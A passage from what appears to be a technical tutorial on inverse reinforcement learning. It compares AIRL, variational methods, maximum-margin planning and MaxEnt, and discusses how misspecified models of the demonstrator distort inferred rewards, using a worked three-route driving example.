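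Improving the controller helps correct the rewards of trajectories that nobody demonstrated. If one of these trajectories has too high a reward, the controller tends to move towards it and produce samples near it, and the next update lowers the reward. This works only if the controller finds the trajectory.

### Training a classifier instead

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) relates guided cost learning to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces imitations and a classifier tries to tell them from real data. Gleave and Toyer report that the version that classifies whole trajectories performs poorly. Fu, Luo and Levine developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which classifies single actions. Its estimate of the probability that an action came from the demonstrator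 is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ),

where f is a learned function and π is the learner's policy.

Suppose that, in the three-route example with each route as a single action, the classifier receives equal numbers of trips from the 6–3–1 driver and from a policy that picks routes at random. The best estimate of the probability that a motorway trip came from the driver is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.33), so f is log 0.6, or −0.51. The motorway's reward under the MaxEnt weights is −1.22 and log Z is −0.71, so f equals the reward minus log Z. The classifier learns this difference from examples, without summing over trajectories.

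The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, or f plus a bonus for randomness. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. At the ideal end point, the policy matches the demonstrator and D is ½ everywhere. AIRL needs an environment in which to run the policy, and a policy whose action probabilities it can compute.

For a sequence of decisions, f converges at best to Q − V, the advantage of an action over the soft value of the state. This mixes the action's immediate reward with its later consequences. To separate them, AIRL writes f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Gleave and Toyer prove that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, but only at the ideal end point and under strong conditions. The reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and chains of shared predecessors must link all the states. An ordinary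 grid fails the last condition because, if its squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour. Adding an action that stays in place fixes this. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard benchmarks satisfy the condition.

They also point out that no one has proved that training reaches the ideal end point. The classifier's gradient matches the MaxEnt gradient if f is already the advantage function of some reward, but training does not ensure that it is.

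Good performance doesn't prove that AIRL has found the right reward. Many implementations assume that the reward is zero once an episode ends. If the reward network outputs only positive rewards, the policy learns to prolong the episode, whatever the demonstrator wanted. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, a fixed positive reward for every step before a fall is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour.

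*Understanding the Relation Between Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Behaviour Cloning* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) places AIRL in a wider family of methods that also penalise the cost function.

### Variational methods

Variational methods replace a difficult distribution with a simpler one, q, and adjust q to make it as close as possible. For Z in a deterministic world, they use the inequality

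log Z ≥ E_q[ r(τ) ] + H(q).

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the MaxEnt distribution. With q uniform over the three routes, the right-hand side is −0.95, which is the average log Ẑ from one sample. The controller step in guided cost learning raises this bound because it rewards both good trajectories and randomness. But if q is too simple, the estimate of log Z stays too low no matter how long the learner trains.

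Two methods from 2026 use variational distributions to avoid computing Z. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns a distribution over the optimal values Q*(s, a). It models the demonstrator one action at a time, so each probability needs a sum only over the actions in the current state. Given Q*, the reward follows directly:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ].

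Going from values to rewards avoids repeated planning, but it uses the action-level model of Bayesian IRL instead of MaxEnt's trajectory model, so it computes a different likelihood. The method also has to approximate the distribution of the maximum and the average of the Boltzmann probabilities.

With these approximations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states across 100 random grids of 64 cells, compared with 52% for an earlier variational method. Its policies scored 71 on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for optimal behaviour, while a slower sampling method scored 75. Its distribution over rewards is reliable only where the learner has data, so the method works best with extra trajectories from outside the demonstrations.

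*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* assumes that the demonstrator is trying to reach a goal g. By Bayes' theorem,

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) exp( r_g(τ) − log Z_g ),

where r_g is the reward for pursuing g and Z_g is its partition function. Leaving out Z_g can lead to the wrong goal. Suppose there are ten possible trajectories, and passing through the goal earns a reward of 2. Eight trajectories pass through the main square, but only one passes through the stadium. If the demonstrated trajectory passes through both, it earns 2 under either goal. But Z is 8e² + 2 = 61 for the square and e² + 9 = 16 for the stadium, so with equal priors the stadium is 3.7 times as likely.

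The method trains a network to infer goals from trajectories, which avoids computing Z_g for each goal. The agent proposes its own goals and practises reaching them, so this training needs no demonstrations. However, a goal may not capture everything the demonstrator cares about. For example, a single destination can't explain why the 6–3–1 driver uses three different routes to work.

### The margin method needs only the best path

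MaxEnt needs a sum over trajectories, whereas MMP only needs to find one maximum, the best loss-augmented path, for each demonstration at each update. On a small map this saves little time, since a backward pass takes about as long with a maximum as with a sum. The advantage is greater on a large map, where a planner such as A* can ignore most states. A* explores states in order of the cost so far plus an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. Once it has found a path to the goal, it can skip every state that could not lead to a lower-cost one. A sum can't take this shortcut because the other trajectories can make up nearly all of Z. In the example with 50 junctions, the best trajectory accounts for only 1 part in 6.3 million.

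MMP still requires a model of where actions lead, and A* needs costs that stay positive after the learner subtracts the path loss. On very large maps, even finding the best path can take too long, so the learner may have to use a planner that returns a good path that may not be the best.

Suppose the planner's path always scores within δ of the best one. The computed hinge loss is then too low by at most δ, and the subgradient method still gets within about δ of the minimum, apart from the usual error due to step size. If the robot uses the same planner after training, the guarantee on its path loss weakens to the computed hinge loss plus 2δ, with one δ for the planner's error during training and one for its error in the final plan.

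The result can be much worse if the planner always misses the same path. Suppose the driver demonstrates the main road, the required margin is 1, and the planner never finds the motorway. The smallest weights that put the main road 1 ahead of the back streets are (0, 0.5). The learner computes a hinge loss of zero and stops. But under these weights the motorway scores 0 and the main road scores −1, so a planner that searched all three routes would choose the motorway. If the learner had included the motorway in training, the weights would have been (2, 0.5), and the main road would have led both alternatives by 1.

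## How are the two methods related mathematically?

MaxEnt sums over all paths and MMP looks for the best one. In a deterministic world, both methods minimise special cases of a single function. For one demonstrated path τᵢ, the function is

(1/β) log Σ exp( β [ w · f(τ) + ε Lᵢ(τ) ] ) − w · f(τᵢ),

where the sum runs over all paths τ between the same endpoints, and Lᵢ(τ) is the path loss. The number ε sets how much the path loss counts, and β sets how closely the sum imitates a maximum. The learner averages the function over the demonstrations, adds any penalty on the weights and looks for the minimum.

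With β = 1 and ε = 0, the function is log Z(w) − w · f(τᵢ), which is the negative log-probability of the demonstration under MaxEnt. With ε = 1, it approaches MMP's hinge loss as β goes to infinity. *Learning Structured Classifiers with Dual Coordinate Ascent* (Martins, Gimpel and colleagues, 2010) presents this family for language processing problems and notes that every member is convex when β > 0 and ε ≥ 0.

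### From a sum to a maximum

The limit follows from a short argument. Let m be the largest of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ. The sum of the terms exp(βxⱼ) contains exp(βm), and none of its n terms is larger than that, so

exp(βm) ≤ Σ exp(βxⱼ) ≤ n exp(βm).

Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

m ≤ (1/β) log Σ exp(βxⱼ) ≤ m + (log n)/β.

As β grows, the last term shrinks to zero, so the middle expression approaches m. If the numbers xⱼ are the loss-augmented rewards w · f(τ) + Lᵢ(τ), then m is the reward of the loss-augmented plan, and subtracting w · f(τᵢ) gives the hinge loss.

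The three routes can serve as a check. Under the MaxEnt weights for the 6–3–1 driver, (0.405, 0.549), the motorway has a reward of −1.22, the main road −1.91 and the back streets −3.01. Suppose the demonstration is one motorway trip and the other two routes have a path loss of 1. The path loss raises the main road to −0.91, which is now the maximum, so the hinge loss is −0.91 + 1.22 = 0.31. The function approaches this value as β increases:

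| β | Without path loss (ε = 0) | With path loss (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 1.034 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.311 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.307 |

The top left entry is −log 0.6, the MaxEnt loss for a motorway trip, and the bottom right entry is MMP's loss.

On a large map, β may have to be much larger to get close to the limit, because the number of paths, n, is larger. For the robot with 138 billion paths, log n is about 25.6, so the inequality guarantees a gap below 0.1 only when β is above 256. The true gap is usually smaller, since it reaches (log n)/β only if all the paths tie.

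The gradients converge too. For any β, the gradient is the average features under a distribution proportional to exp(β[w · f(τ) + εLᵢ(τ)]), minus the demonstrated features. As β grows, this distribution concentrates on the loss-augmented plan, and the gradient becomes the one MMP uses. Martins and colleagues also give a version without exponentials. The first term of the function equals the largest value, over all distributions p on paths, of

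E_p[ w · f(τ) + ε Lᵢ(τ) ] + (1/β) H(p).

MaxEnt therefore gives a full bonus for entropy, and the bonus fades to nothing on the way to MMP.

When outcomes are random, the same limit applies at each decision. If (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) replaces log Σ exp Q in the soft Bellman equations, they approach the ordinary Bellman equations as β grows. A method built for Google Maps also includes MaxEnt and MMP as special cases, but it moves between them by changing a planning horizon instead of β.

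### The family's origin in structured prediction

The two objectives were already well known in structured prediction, the branch of machine learning in which each answer has many interdependent parts. One example is named-entity recognition, where a program labels the words in a sentence that refer to people, places or organisations. In IRL, the map corresponds to the sentence and a path corresponds to a labelling. The number of possible labellings grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, just as the number of paths grows with the size of the map.

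A conditional random field, which Lafferty and colleagues introduced in 2001, gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Training it by maximum likelihood uses β = 1 and ε = 0, as MaxEnt does. A structured support vector machine requires the correct answer to score higher than each wrong one, by a margin that grows with the wrong answer's error. Ratliff and colleagues obtained MMP by treating imitation as this kind of problem.

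Softmax-margin, with β = 1 and ε = 1, lies between the two methods. In *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, Gimpel and Smith (2010) describe it as a likelihood with a measure of error added inside the exponentials, or equivalently as a margin method with a soft maximum. They generalised an approach from speech recognition and tested softmax-margin on named entities in news articles. It scored 85.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, compared with 85.46 for maximum likelihood and 85.28 for maximum margin. Both differences were statistically significant but small. In the lecture slides *Probability and Structure in Natural Language Processing*, Smith (2012) expected no large differences between likelihood and margin training when correct answers are available to learn from.

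Other researchers also treated β as adjustable. *Marginal Structured SVM with Hidden Variables* (2014) uses separate temperatures (1/β) for the visible and hidden parts of an answer, and credits similar ideas to Hazan and Urtasun (2010) and Schwing and colleagues (2012).

### What the margin term does

Setting ε to zero and letting β grow leaves

max over τ of w · f(τ) − w · f(τᵢ),

the gap between the best possible reward and the demonstrated reward. This gap is never negative, and it is zero when w = 0, so the zero reward always minimises it. If some other reward makes every demonstration optimal, that reward ties with zero, and any penalty on large weights breaks the tie in favour of zero. For the 6–3–1 driver there isn't even a tie, because no other linear reward makes all ten trips optimal.

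With the path loss included, the zero reward no longer automatically minimizes the hinge loss. Every path scores the same under the zero reward, so the hinge loss equals the largest path loss on the map, which is 1 per trip in the route example. For the driver who always takes the motorway, the weights (−0.2, 0.4) reduce the hinge loss to 0. But MMP still returns zero weights for the 4–3–3 driver.

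MaxEnt needs no margin to rule out the zero reward, because that reward predicts equal use of all three routes and so has an average loss of log 3, or 1.10, on any record. The fitted weights for the 6–3–1 driver reduce the loss to 0.90. The zero reward is the best fit only if the demonstrator's mean features equal those of a traveller who chooses each route with equal probability.

Describing MMP as MaxEnt for a perfectly rational demonstrator is therefore misleading. With ε = 0, the function is the negative log-likelihood of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with rationality coefficient β, divided by β. The next table gives the weights that minimise the unregularised average for the 6–3–1 driver.

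| β | Weights without path loss (ε = 0) | Weights with path loss (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.41, 0.55) | (0.08, 0.61) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.27) | (−0.32, 0.30) |
| 10 | (0.04, 0.05) | (−0.85, 0.05) |
| ∞ | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Without the path loss, the fitted model predicts the same 6–3–1 split at every finite β, because only the product of β and the reward affects its predictions. Assuming a more rational driver, with a larger β, therefore means explaining the same four trips off the motorway with weaker preferences, which shrink to zero as β goes to infinity. With the path loss, the weights move from softmax-margin's answer to MMP's as β grows. The path loss has a fixed size, so the learner can no longer offset a larger β just by shrinking the reward.

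The value of ε makes little difference to MMP as long as it is positive. Doubling ε doubles the unregularised weights and leaves the planned routes unchanged. With regularisation, it has the same effect on the routes as doubling λ.

Removing the margin while keeping the maximum gives the loss used by the structured perceptron, an older learning algorithm. The perceptron's weights don't have to end at zero, because its basic version stops changing them as soon as every correct answer scores highest, even by a tiny amount. But Ratliff and colleagues found that it overfitted very quickly when they trained it on 600 examples to read handwritten words. The version with the margin made noticeably fewer mistakes on 5,500 new examples.

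### Both methods as Bayesian estimates

Choi and Kim proved in 2011 that several IRL methods, including versions of MMP and MaxEnt, have a common Bayesian form. As in Bayesian IRL, the learner combines a prior with a likelihood, but it returns only the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They allow any likelihood of the form

P(data | w) ∝ exp( ζ F(data, w) ),

where F measures how well the reward fits the record and ζ is a positive scale. For MaxEnt, F is the log-likelihood and the prior is uniform, so the MAP estimate is just the maximum likelihood estimate.

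For MMP, F is the demonstrated value minus the optimal value, and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ². The logarithm of likelihood times prior is then, apart from a constant,

ζ (demonstrated value − optimal value) − ‖w‖² / (2σ²).

Dividing by ζ and reversing the sign gives something to minimise:

(optimal value − demonstrated value) + ‖w‖² / (2ζσ²).

This is MMP's objective without the path loss, with λ = 1/(ζσ²). A strong penalty on the weights corresponds to a firm prior belief that they are near zero.

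Choi and Kim state openly that their result covers MMP "without the loss function", but the omission matters a great deal. In a deterministic world, zero weights minimise both terms of the last expression. Unless something else restricts the weights, the method that the theorem describes always returns the zero reward, whatever the demonstrator does. The algebra would work equally well with the path loss inside F, which would give MMP as people use it. (The proof that Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, print also has a sign error for the variant of MMP that squares the gap. A minus sign in front of the square repairs it.)

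More fundamentally, MMP's likelihood is not a probability distribution. For each reward, the probabilities of all possible records should sum to 1. For a single trip with ζ = 1, the three routes each get exp(0) = 1 under the zero reward, for a total of 3. Under the weights (0.405, 0.549), they get 1, 1/2 and 1/6, for a total of 5/3. The sign ∝ omits a factor that depends on the reward, which the learner is trying to infer.

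Dividing the scores by their totals fixes this. The zero reward then gives each route a probability of one third, and the other weights give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are the MaxEnt probabilities, because the optimal value cancels when we normalise, leaving exp(ζ w · f(τ)) divided by its sum over the routes. MMP's likelihood without the path loss therefore replaces the partition function of a Boltzmann likelihood with its largest term. This replacement favours the zero reward, because every route then gets the top score and there is no penalty for ties.

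The theorem still helps separate the fit from the prior. For example, the Gaussian prior can also be combined with the MaxEnt likelihood, which gives MaxEnt with a squared penalty on the weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

### What differs in use

Only MaxEnt fits probabilities. Putting MMP's weights into the exponential formula also gives probabilities, but they depend on the path loss the designer chose. For the 6–3–1 driver, MMP's weights are (−1, 0), which would give the motorway 58% of trips and each of the other routes 21%. The path loss sets the motorway's reward 1 above the others'. If the designer had chosen a path loss of 3, the difference would be 3 and the motorway's share 91%, with no change in the driver's behaviour.

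With light enough regularisation, MMP returns the same weights, (−1, 0), for any driver who takes the motorway on more than half of the trips and each of the other two routes at least once. Drivers with records of 6–3–1, 6–1–3 and 8–1–1 all get these weights. MaxEnt returns different weights for each of the three, and its weights for the 6–1–3 record imply that the driver likes difficult turns.

Statisticians call a method consistent if enough data lead it to the right answer. Maximum likelihood is consistent when the true choice probabilities belong to the assumed family, as Smith notes. The usual hinge loss is not consistent when there are more than two options, which is why MMP can miss the 4–3–3 driver's favourite route. *Conditional Random Fields and Support Vector Machines* (2010) mentions a hinge loss that is consistent, but it sums a penalty over every wrong answer. This sum is intractable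 when the number of answers grows exponentially, so MMP would lose the advantage of needing only the best path.

MMP lets the designer decide which mistakes matter during training. Suppose the driver always takes the motorway and the back streets pass a school, so the designer gives the back-street route a path loss of 3 and leaves the main road at 1. The smallest weights that meet the margins change from (−0.2, 0.4) to (−0.18, 0.71), and the learner now avoids difficult turns more strongly. The designer may want this in a robot, but it is hard to defend as an estimate of what the driver wants, because the driver did nothing differently.

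MaxEnt's training distinguishes wrong routes only by their features. If the highest-scoring route is not the demonstrated one, the demonstrated route has probability at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. A loss below log 2 therefore guarantees that the highest-scoring route is the demonstrated one, but a larger loss doesn't limit how bad a wrong route can be. Adding the path loss inside the exponentials restores that limit. *Blending Learning and Inference in Structured Prediction* (2012) shows this using the left half of the inequality above. The soft maximum is at least as large as the hinge loss, which is at least as large as the path loss of the learner's plan.

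Gimpel and Smith present softmax-margin as combining a penalty for errors with a probabilistic interpretation. However, for the 6–3–1 driver, the softmax-margin weights in the table give probabilities of 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07, rather than the observed 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The path loss makes the learner overstate how often the driver takes the most popular route, and more trips in the same proportions would not correct this.

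A user who wants accurate probabilities can instead leave the losses out of training and apply them when making a decision. Suppose a city is deciding where to post a crossing guard for one of the driver's trips. Failing to predict a trip through the back streets carries a loss of 10, and any other wrong guess carries a loss of 1. Under the MaxEnt probabilities, guessing the motorway has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3, while guessing the back streets has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The guard should go to the back streets, even though the driver will probably take the motorway.

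## What if the demonstrator's errors are not random noise?

The Boltzmann model assumes that errors can go in any direction and become rarer as the lost reward grows. But many human errors have a consistent direction. Armstrong and Mindermann list inconsistency over time, loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs, and conclude that such errors limit the use of IRL for tasks that people find nontrivial.

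### A driver who is wrong about one road

Suppose a new driver's true weights are (1, 1), so that one difficult turn is as bad as ten minutes of travel. The driver chooses among the usual three routes as the Boltzmann model assumes, but wrongly believes, because of old roadworks, that the motorway takes 50 minutes instead of 30.

| Route | True reward | Reward the driver expects | Share of trips |
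|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −3 | −5 | 24.5% |
| Main road | −4 | −4 | 66.5% |
| Back streets | −6 | −6 | 9.0% |

The learner knows the real travel times but not the driver's belief. The shares of the main road and the back streets give 2w₂ = 2, and those of the motorway and the main road give 2w₂ − w₁ = −1, so the fitted weights are (3, 1). These weights reproduce the record perfectly, but they overstate the driver's dislike of travel time by a factor of three. They also make the main road look better than the motorway, with a value of −8 against −9. An assistant that relied on them would take the main road every time, which would leave the driver worse off by the equivalent of ten minutes per trip.

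More data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. The true weight on time is 1, but if the shares stay as in the table, the approximate 95% confidence interval narrows from 1.0 to 5.0 after 20 trips, to 2.4 to 3.6 after 200 and 2.8 to 3.2 after 2,000. MMP does no better. With light regularisation it returns (2, 0.5), which also favours the main road.

A fourth route would give the learner some sign that something is wrong. The coast road takes 30 minutes and has two difficult turns, so this driver expects a reward of −5 from it and uses it as often as the motorway. The motorway actually takes just as long and has fewer turns. No weights on time and turns can explain both this equal use and the driver's preference for the main road over the back streets.

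But the warning doesn't identify the cause. If the learner adds a feature that marks the motorway, the fit becomes perfect again, with weights of 1 on time and turns and a motorway penalty equivalent to 20 minutes. Those weights would correctly describe somebody who hates motorways, but our driver avoids the motorway because they don't know that the roadworks have finished.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) allows for demonstrators who do not behave as the learner assumes. Its setting is more general, in that the learner chooses the environment for each demonstration. The error due to limited data shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. A mismatch between the assumed and the real demonstrator adds a further error, proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. Misjudging how random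 the demonstrator is counts as such a mismatch, because Villin and colleagues evaluate a policy partly by its randomness.

### When the rationality coefficient matters

Behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward, so assuming the wrong β for a single demonstrator rescales the reward weights without changing the best route under those weights. This no longer holds when the learner pools demonstrators of different skill.

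Suppose two drivers both have the true weights (1, 1). The careful one, with β = 2, takes the motorway on 88% of trips, while the careless one, with β = 0.2, takes the three routes on 42%, 35% and 23% of trips. If each contributes half of the data and the learner is fitted with a common β of 1, it returns weights of about (−0.34, 0.34). These weights imply that the drivers enjoy long journeys, although both dislike them. The error arises because a mixture of two Boltzmann distributions generally isn't a Boltzmann distribution, so the learner distorts the weights to match it.

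Fitting the drivers separately gives (2, 2) and (0.2, 0.2). If we assume they have the same preferences, we can conclude that the first driver is ten times as consistent as the second. Without that assumption, the drivers could just as well be equally consistent, with the first having preferences ten times as strong.

A prior on the reward, or a penalty on the weights, also makes β matter. If v = βw, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² equals (λ/2β²)‖v‖², so doubling β makes the penalty on v four times weaker. For the driver who always takes the motorway, a penalty with λ = 0.1 gives a motorway probability of 94.5% when β = 1 and 98.1% when β = 2. Assuming a more rational demonstrator therefore gives the data more weight relative to the prior.

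This may explain the results of an experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose method uses a prior. The researchers used four values of β to create demonstrators in small grid worlds, with behavior ranging from random to optimal. For each kind of demonstrator, they trained the method under all four assumed values, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They then compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less rational than it really was. Overall, a slight underestimate of rationality did less harm than an overestimate. A learner that overestimates rationality treats each mistake as stronger evidence about the reward than it is, which matters most when the learner has seen only a few actions. The experiment measured action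 probabilities, so it does not directly show how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

The misinformed driver is one case among many. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out in general which mismatches a behavioural model can tolerate. Write f for the model that the learner assumes, and g for the way the demonstrator really turns rewards into behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at some reward R̂ that satisfies

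f(R̂) = g(R),

where R is the true reward. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R̂ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f leads to an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires R̂ and R to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

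| Assumed model | Mismatches that keep the optimal policies right | Mismatches that keep the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann, for single actions | any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, with no simple description | a wrong weight on entropy |

The optimality model fails the stronger standard even when it is correct, because two rewards can share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard much more easily. The best action only has to remain the most common one, however the probability of an error depends on how much reward it loses.

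The misinformed driver fails this condition by taking the main road most often. If the driver had believed that the motorway takes 35 minutes, the driver would still have taken it most often. The fitted weights would then have been (1.5, 1), which correctly rank the motorway best but still get the full ranking of policies wrong. A policy that takes the motorway on 70% of trips and the back streets on 30% really earns −3.9 on average, which is better than the −4 from always taking the main road. Under the fitted weights, it earns −5.25, which is worse than the main road's −5.

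Maximum causal entropy behaviour can also violate the Boltzmann model's condition. Suppose one road leads to a single route with a reward of 0, and another leads to three routes with a reward of −0.5 each. A demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy policy takes the second road 65% of the time because it leads to more routes. A learner that assumes the action-level Boltzmann model would wrongly infer that the second road leads to the better route.

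These theorems concern behavioural models rather than algorithms, so the one about optimality is not a theorem about MMP. Its definition of robustness excludes behaviour that the assumed model makes impossible, whereas MMP's slack variables exist to handle such behaviour, along with the slightly unachievable paths that people draw. MMP also chooses among rewards using a path loss and a penalty on the weights, neither of which appears in the theorem. The theorem still matters for a user who reads MMP's weights as preferences because they assume the demonstrator was optimal. If the demonstrator was not, the user has no guarantee that this reading is correct.

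The favourable result for the Boltzmann model applies to the action-level likelihood that Bayesian IRL uses. In a deterministic world, however, MaxEnt corresponds to maximum causal entropy, which is less robust to errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator.

### A wrong discount factor or a wrong map

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, except in trivial environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. The reason lies in the bonuses that the first section described, which a reward can pay on arrival in a state and take back on departure. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ but the true one is γ₂. The learner cannot distinguish the reward r from r + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state. The added terms can be rewritten as

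[γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

Under the true discount factor, the part in square brackets has no effect on behaviour, but the rest rewards the agent for reaching s′. With γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.98 and Φ = 1,000 for some state, that reward is 10. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, a smaller gap between the discount factors does not limit how much this reward can distort behaviour.

Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. If a gamble wins with probability 50%, adding X to the reward for winning and subtracting X from the reward for losing leaves the average reward unchanged. If the real probability is 51%, the same change raises the average by 0.02X, and X can be any size.

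In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct parameter values would give nearly correct rewards, although they left the question open. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed. To measure the distance between two rewards, they removed every difference that cannot affect the order of policies, scaled both rewards to the same length, and took half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards put all policies in the same order and 1 if one order is the reverse of the other. No model of the usual kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5 when the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, however small the error. Skalse and Abate describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, though a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Published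 estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to have the exact discount factor.

Small errors in the observed policy, which finite data always produce, can have an even worse effect. For any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the inferred reward by almost the maximum distance of 1.

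In the route example, a driver with weights of (0.01, 0.01) takes the three routes on 33.8%, 33.4% and 32.8% of trips. A driver with exactly the opposite preferences takes them on 32.9%, 33.2% and 33.9%. An error of about one percentage point is enough to confuse the two. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of terms that have no effect on behaviour.

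The distance used in this second result can exaggerate the harm of a wrong inference because it ignores the strength of preferences. It counts a reversed reward as a total failure even when the driver hardly cares which route to take, so the wrong one would matter little to them. The results about discount factors and transition probabilities are more serious, because the unintended rewards in them can be large compared with the rewards the demonstrator cares about. But they too describe the worst case for a learner that considers every possible reward function.

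### Similar options that the learner counts separately

A learner can also be wrong about what the options are. In the experiment by Bobu and colleagues described earlier, adding near-copies of one path changed people's choices much less than the Boltzmann model predicted.

The problem is hard to avoid when a robot arm can move along a continuum of paths. Bobu and colleagues point out that a path close to the arm's joint limits, or one that squeezes between two obstacles, has few neighbours, while a path through open space has many. The Boltzmann model therefore makes movement through open space more likely, even if all the paths have the same reward.

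Their correction builds on a rule from economics in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "green", and then an option that has it. Options with the same attributes share one portion of probability between them. Bobu and colleagues use the feature totals as the attributes, and soften the rule so that similar totals count as partly the same:

P(τ) ∝ exp(w · f(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′), summed over all trajectories τ′.

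The similarity s(τ, τ′) is largest when the two trajectories have the same features, and falls towards zero as the features move apart:

s(τ, τ′) ∝ exp( −‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖² / 2σ² ).

The bandwidth σ sets how different two trajectories must be to count as separate options.

For example, suppose a new street runs parallel to the main road, takes 22 minutes and has two difficult turns. With the 6–3–1 driver's fitted weights, the plain Boltzmann model lowers the motorway's share from 60% to 47%. With σ = 0.5, the corrected model leaves it at 60%, because the main road and the new street divide what used to be the main road's share. The correction cancels out if σ is close to zero, because no two routes then count as similar, or if σ is very large, because all routes then count as equally similar. In both cases the motorway's share falls to 47%.

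Bobu and colleagues choose the σ whose similarities best describe a sample of trajectories. As printed, this criterion is always maximised at σ = 0, because each trajectory is perfectly similar to itself. Leaving each trajectory out of its own sum fixes this. Their similarity correction also assumes that the demonstrator judges similarity by the features in the reward, so two routes with the same travel time and turns count as one option even if they run through different parts of the city.

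### Is it a preference or a mistake?

All these repairs assume that the learner can recognise a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem from the first section shows that it cannot do so from behaviour alone. They also prove that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward compatible with the observed behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against relying on simplicity to choose between explanations of a person's policy. Any planner and reward that together explain the policy contain enough information to reconstruct it, so describing them can't take much less space than describing the policy itself. Some absurd pairs take hardly any more. In one, the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, so the misinformed driver has no false belief and just likes to drive that way. A sensible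 explanation has to describe the person's goals and biases separately, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer.

They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. A designer could build such assumptions into a learner. One natural assumption is that a person who changes course on hearing the facts was mistaken before. If both drivers were told that the motorway takes 30 minutes, the misinformed driver would start using it, while the driver who hates motorways would not. The learner can run this test, but the designer has to supply the rule for interpreting the result.

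### Better models and better questions

One response to the theorems is to model behaviour more accurately. If the learner finds out what the driver believes about the motorway, it can put 50 minutes in the table instead of 30, and MaxEnt then recovers the true weights of (1, 1). Skalse and Abate list work that builds in known human tendencies, such as overweighting the immediate future or disliking risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. This is encouraging because the worst-case theorems do not rule out that small improvements achieve nothing.

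Another option is to learn the behavioural model from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model and the reward in separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into considerable practical difficulties.

Restricting the possible rewards can also help. A wrong discount factor does damage only if two possible rewards differ by a suitable Φ. If the designer knows that the reward depends on a few features, there may be no such pair. Villin and colleagues obtain their limit on the added error by assuming that the reward is linear in known features, with weights of limited size. They also use a less strict measure of error, which compares the performance of policies instead of whole rewards. However, the true reward has to be in the restricted set.

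The learner can also ask for different demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(τ) ).

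Only the products βᵢwᵢ affect behaviour. If the product for the laptop is near zero, the person may not care about the laptop (wᵢ ≈ 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (βᵢ ≈ 0).

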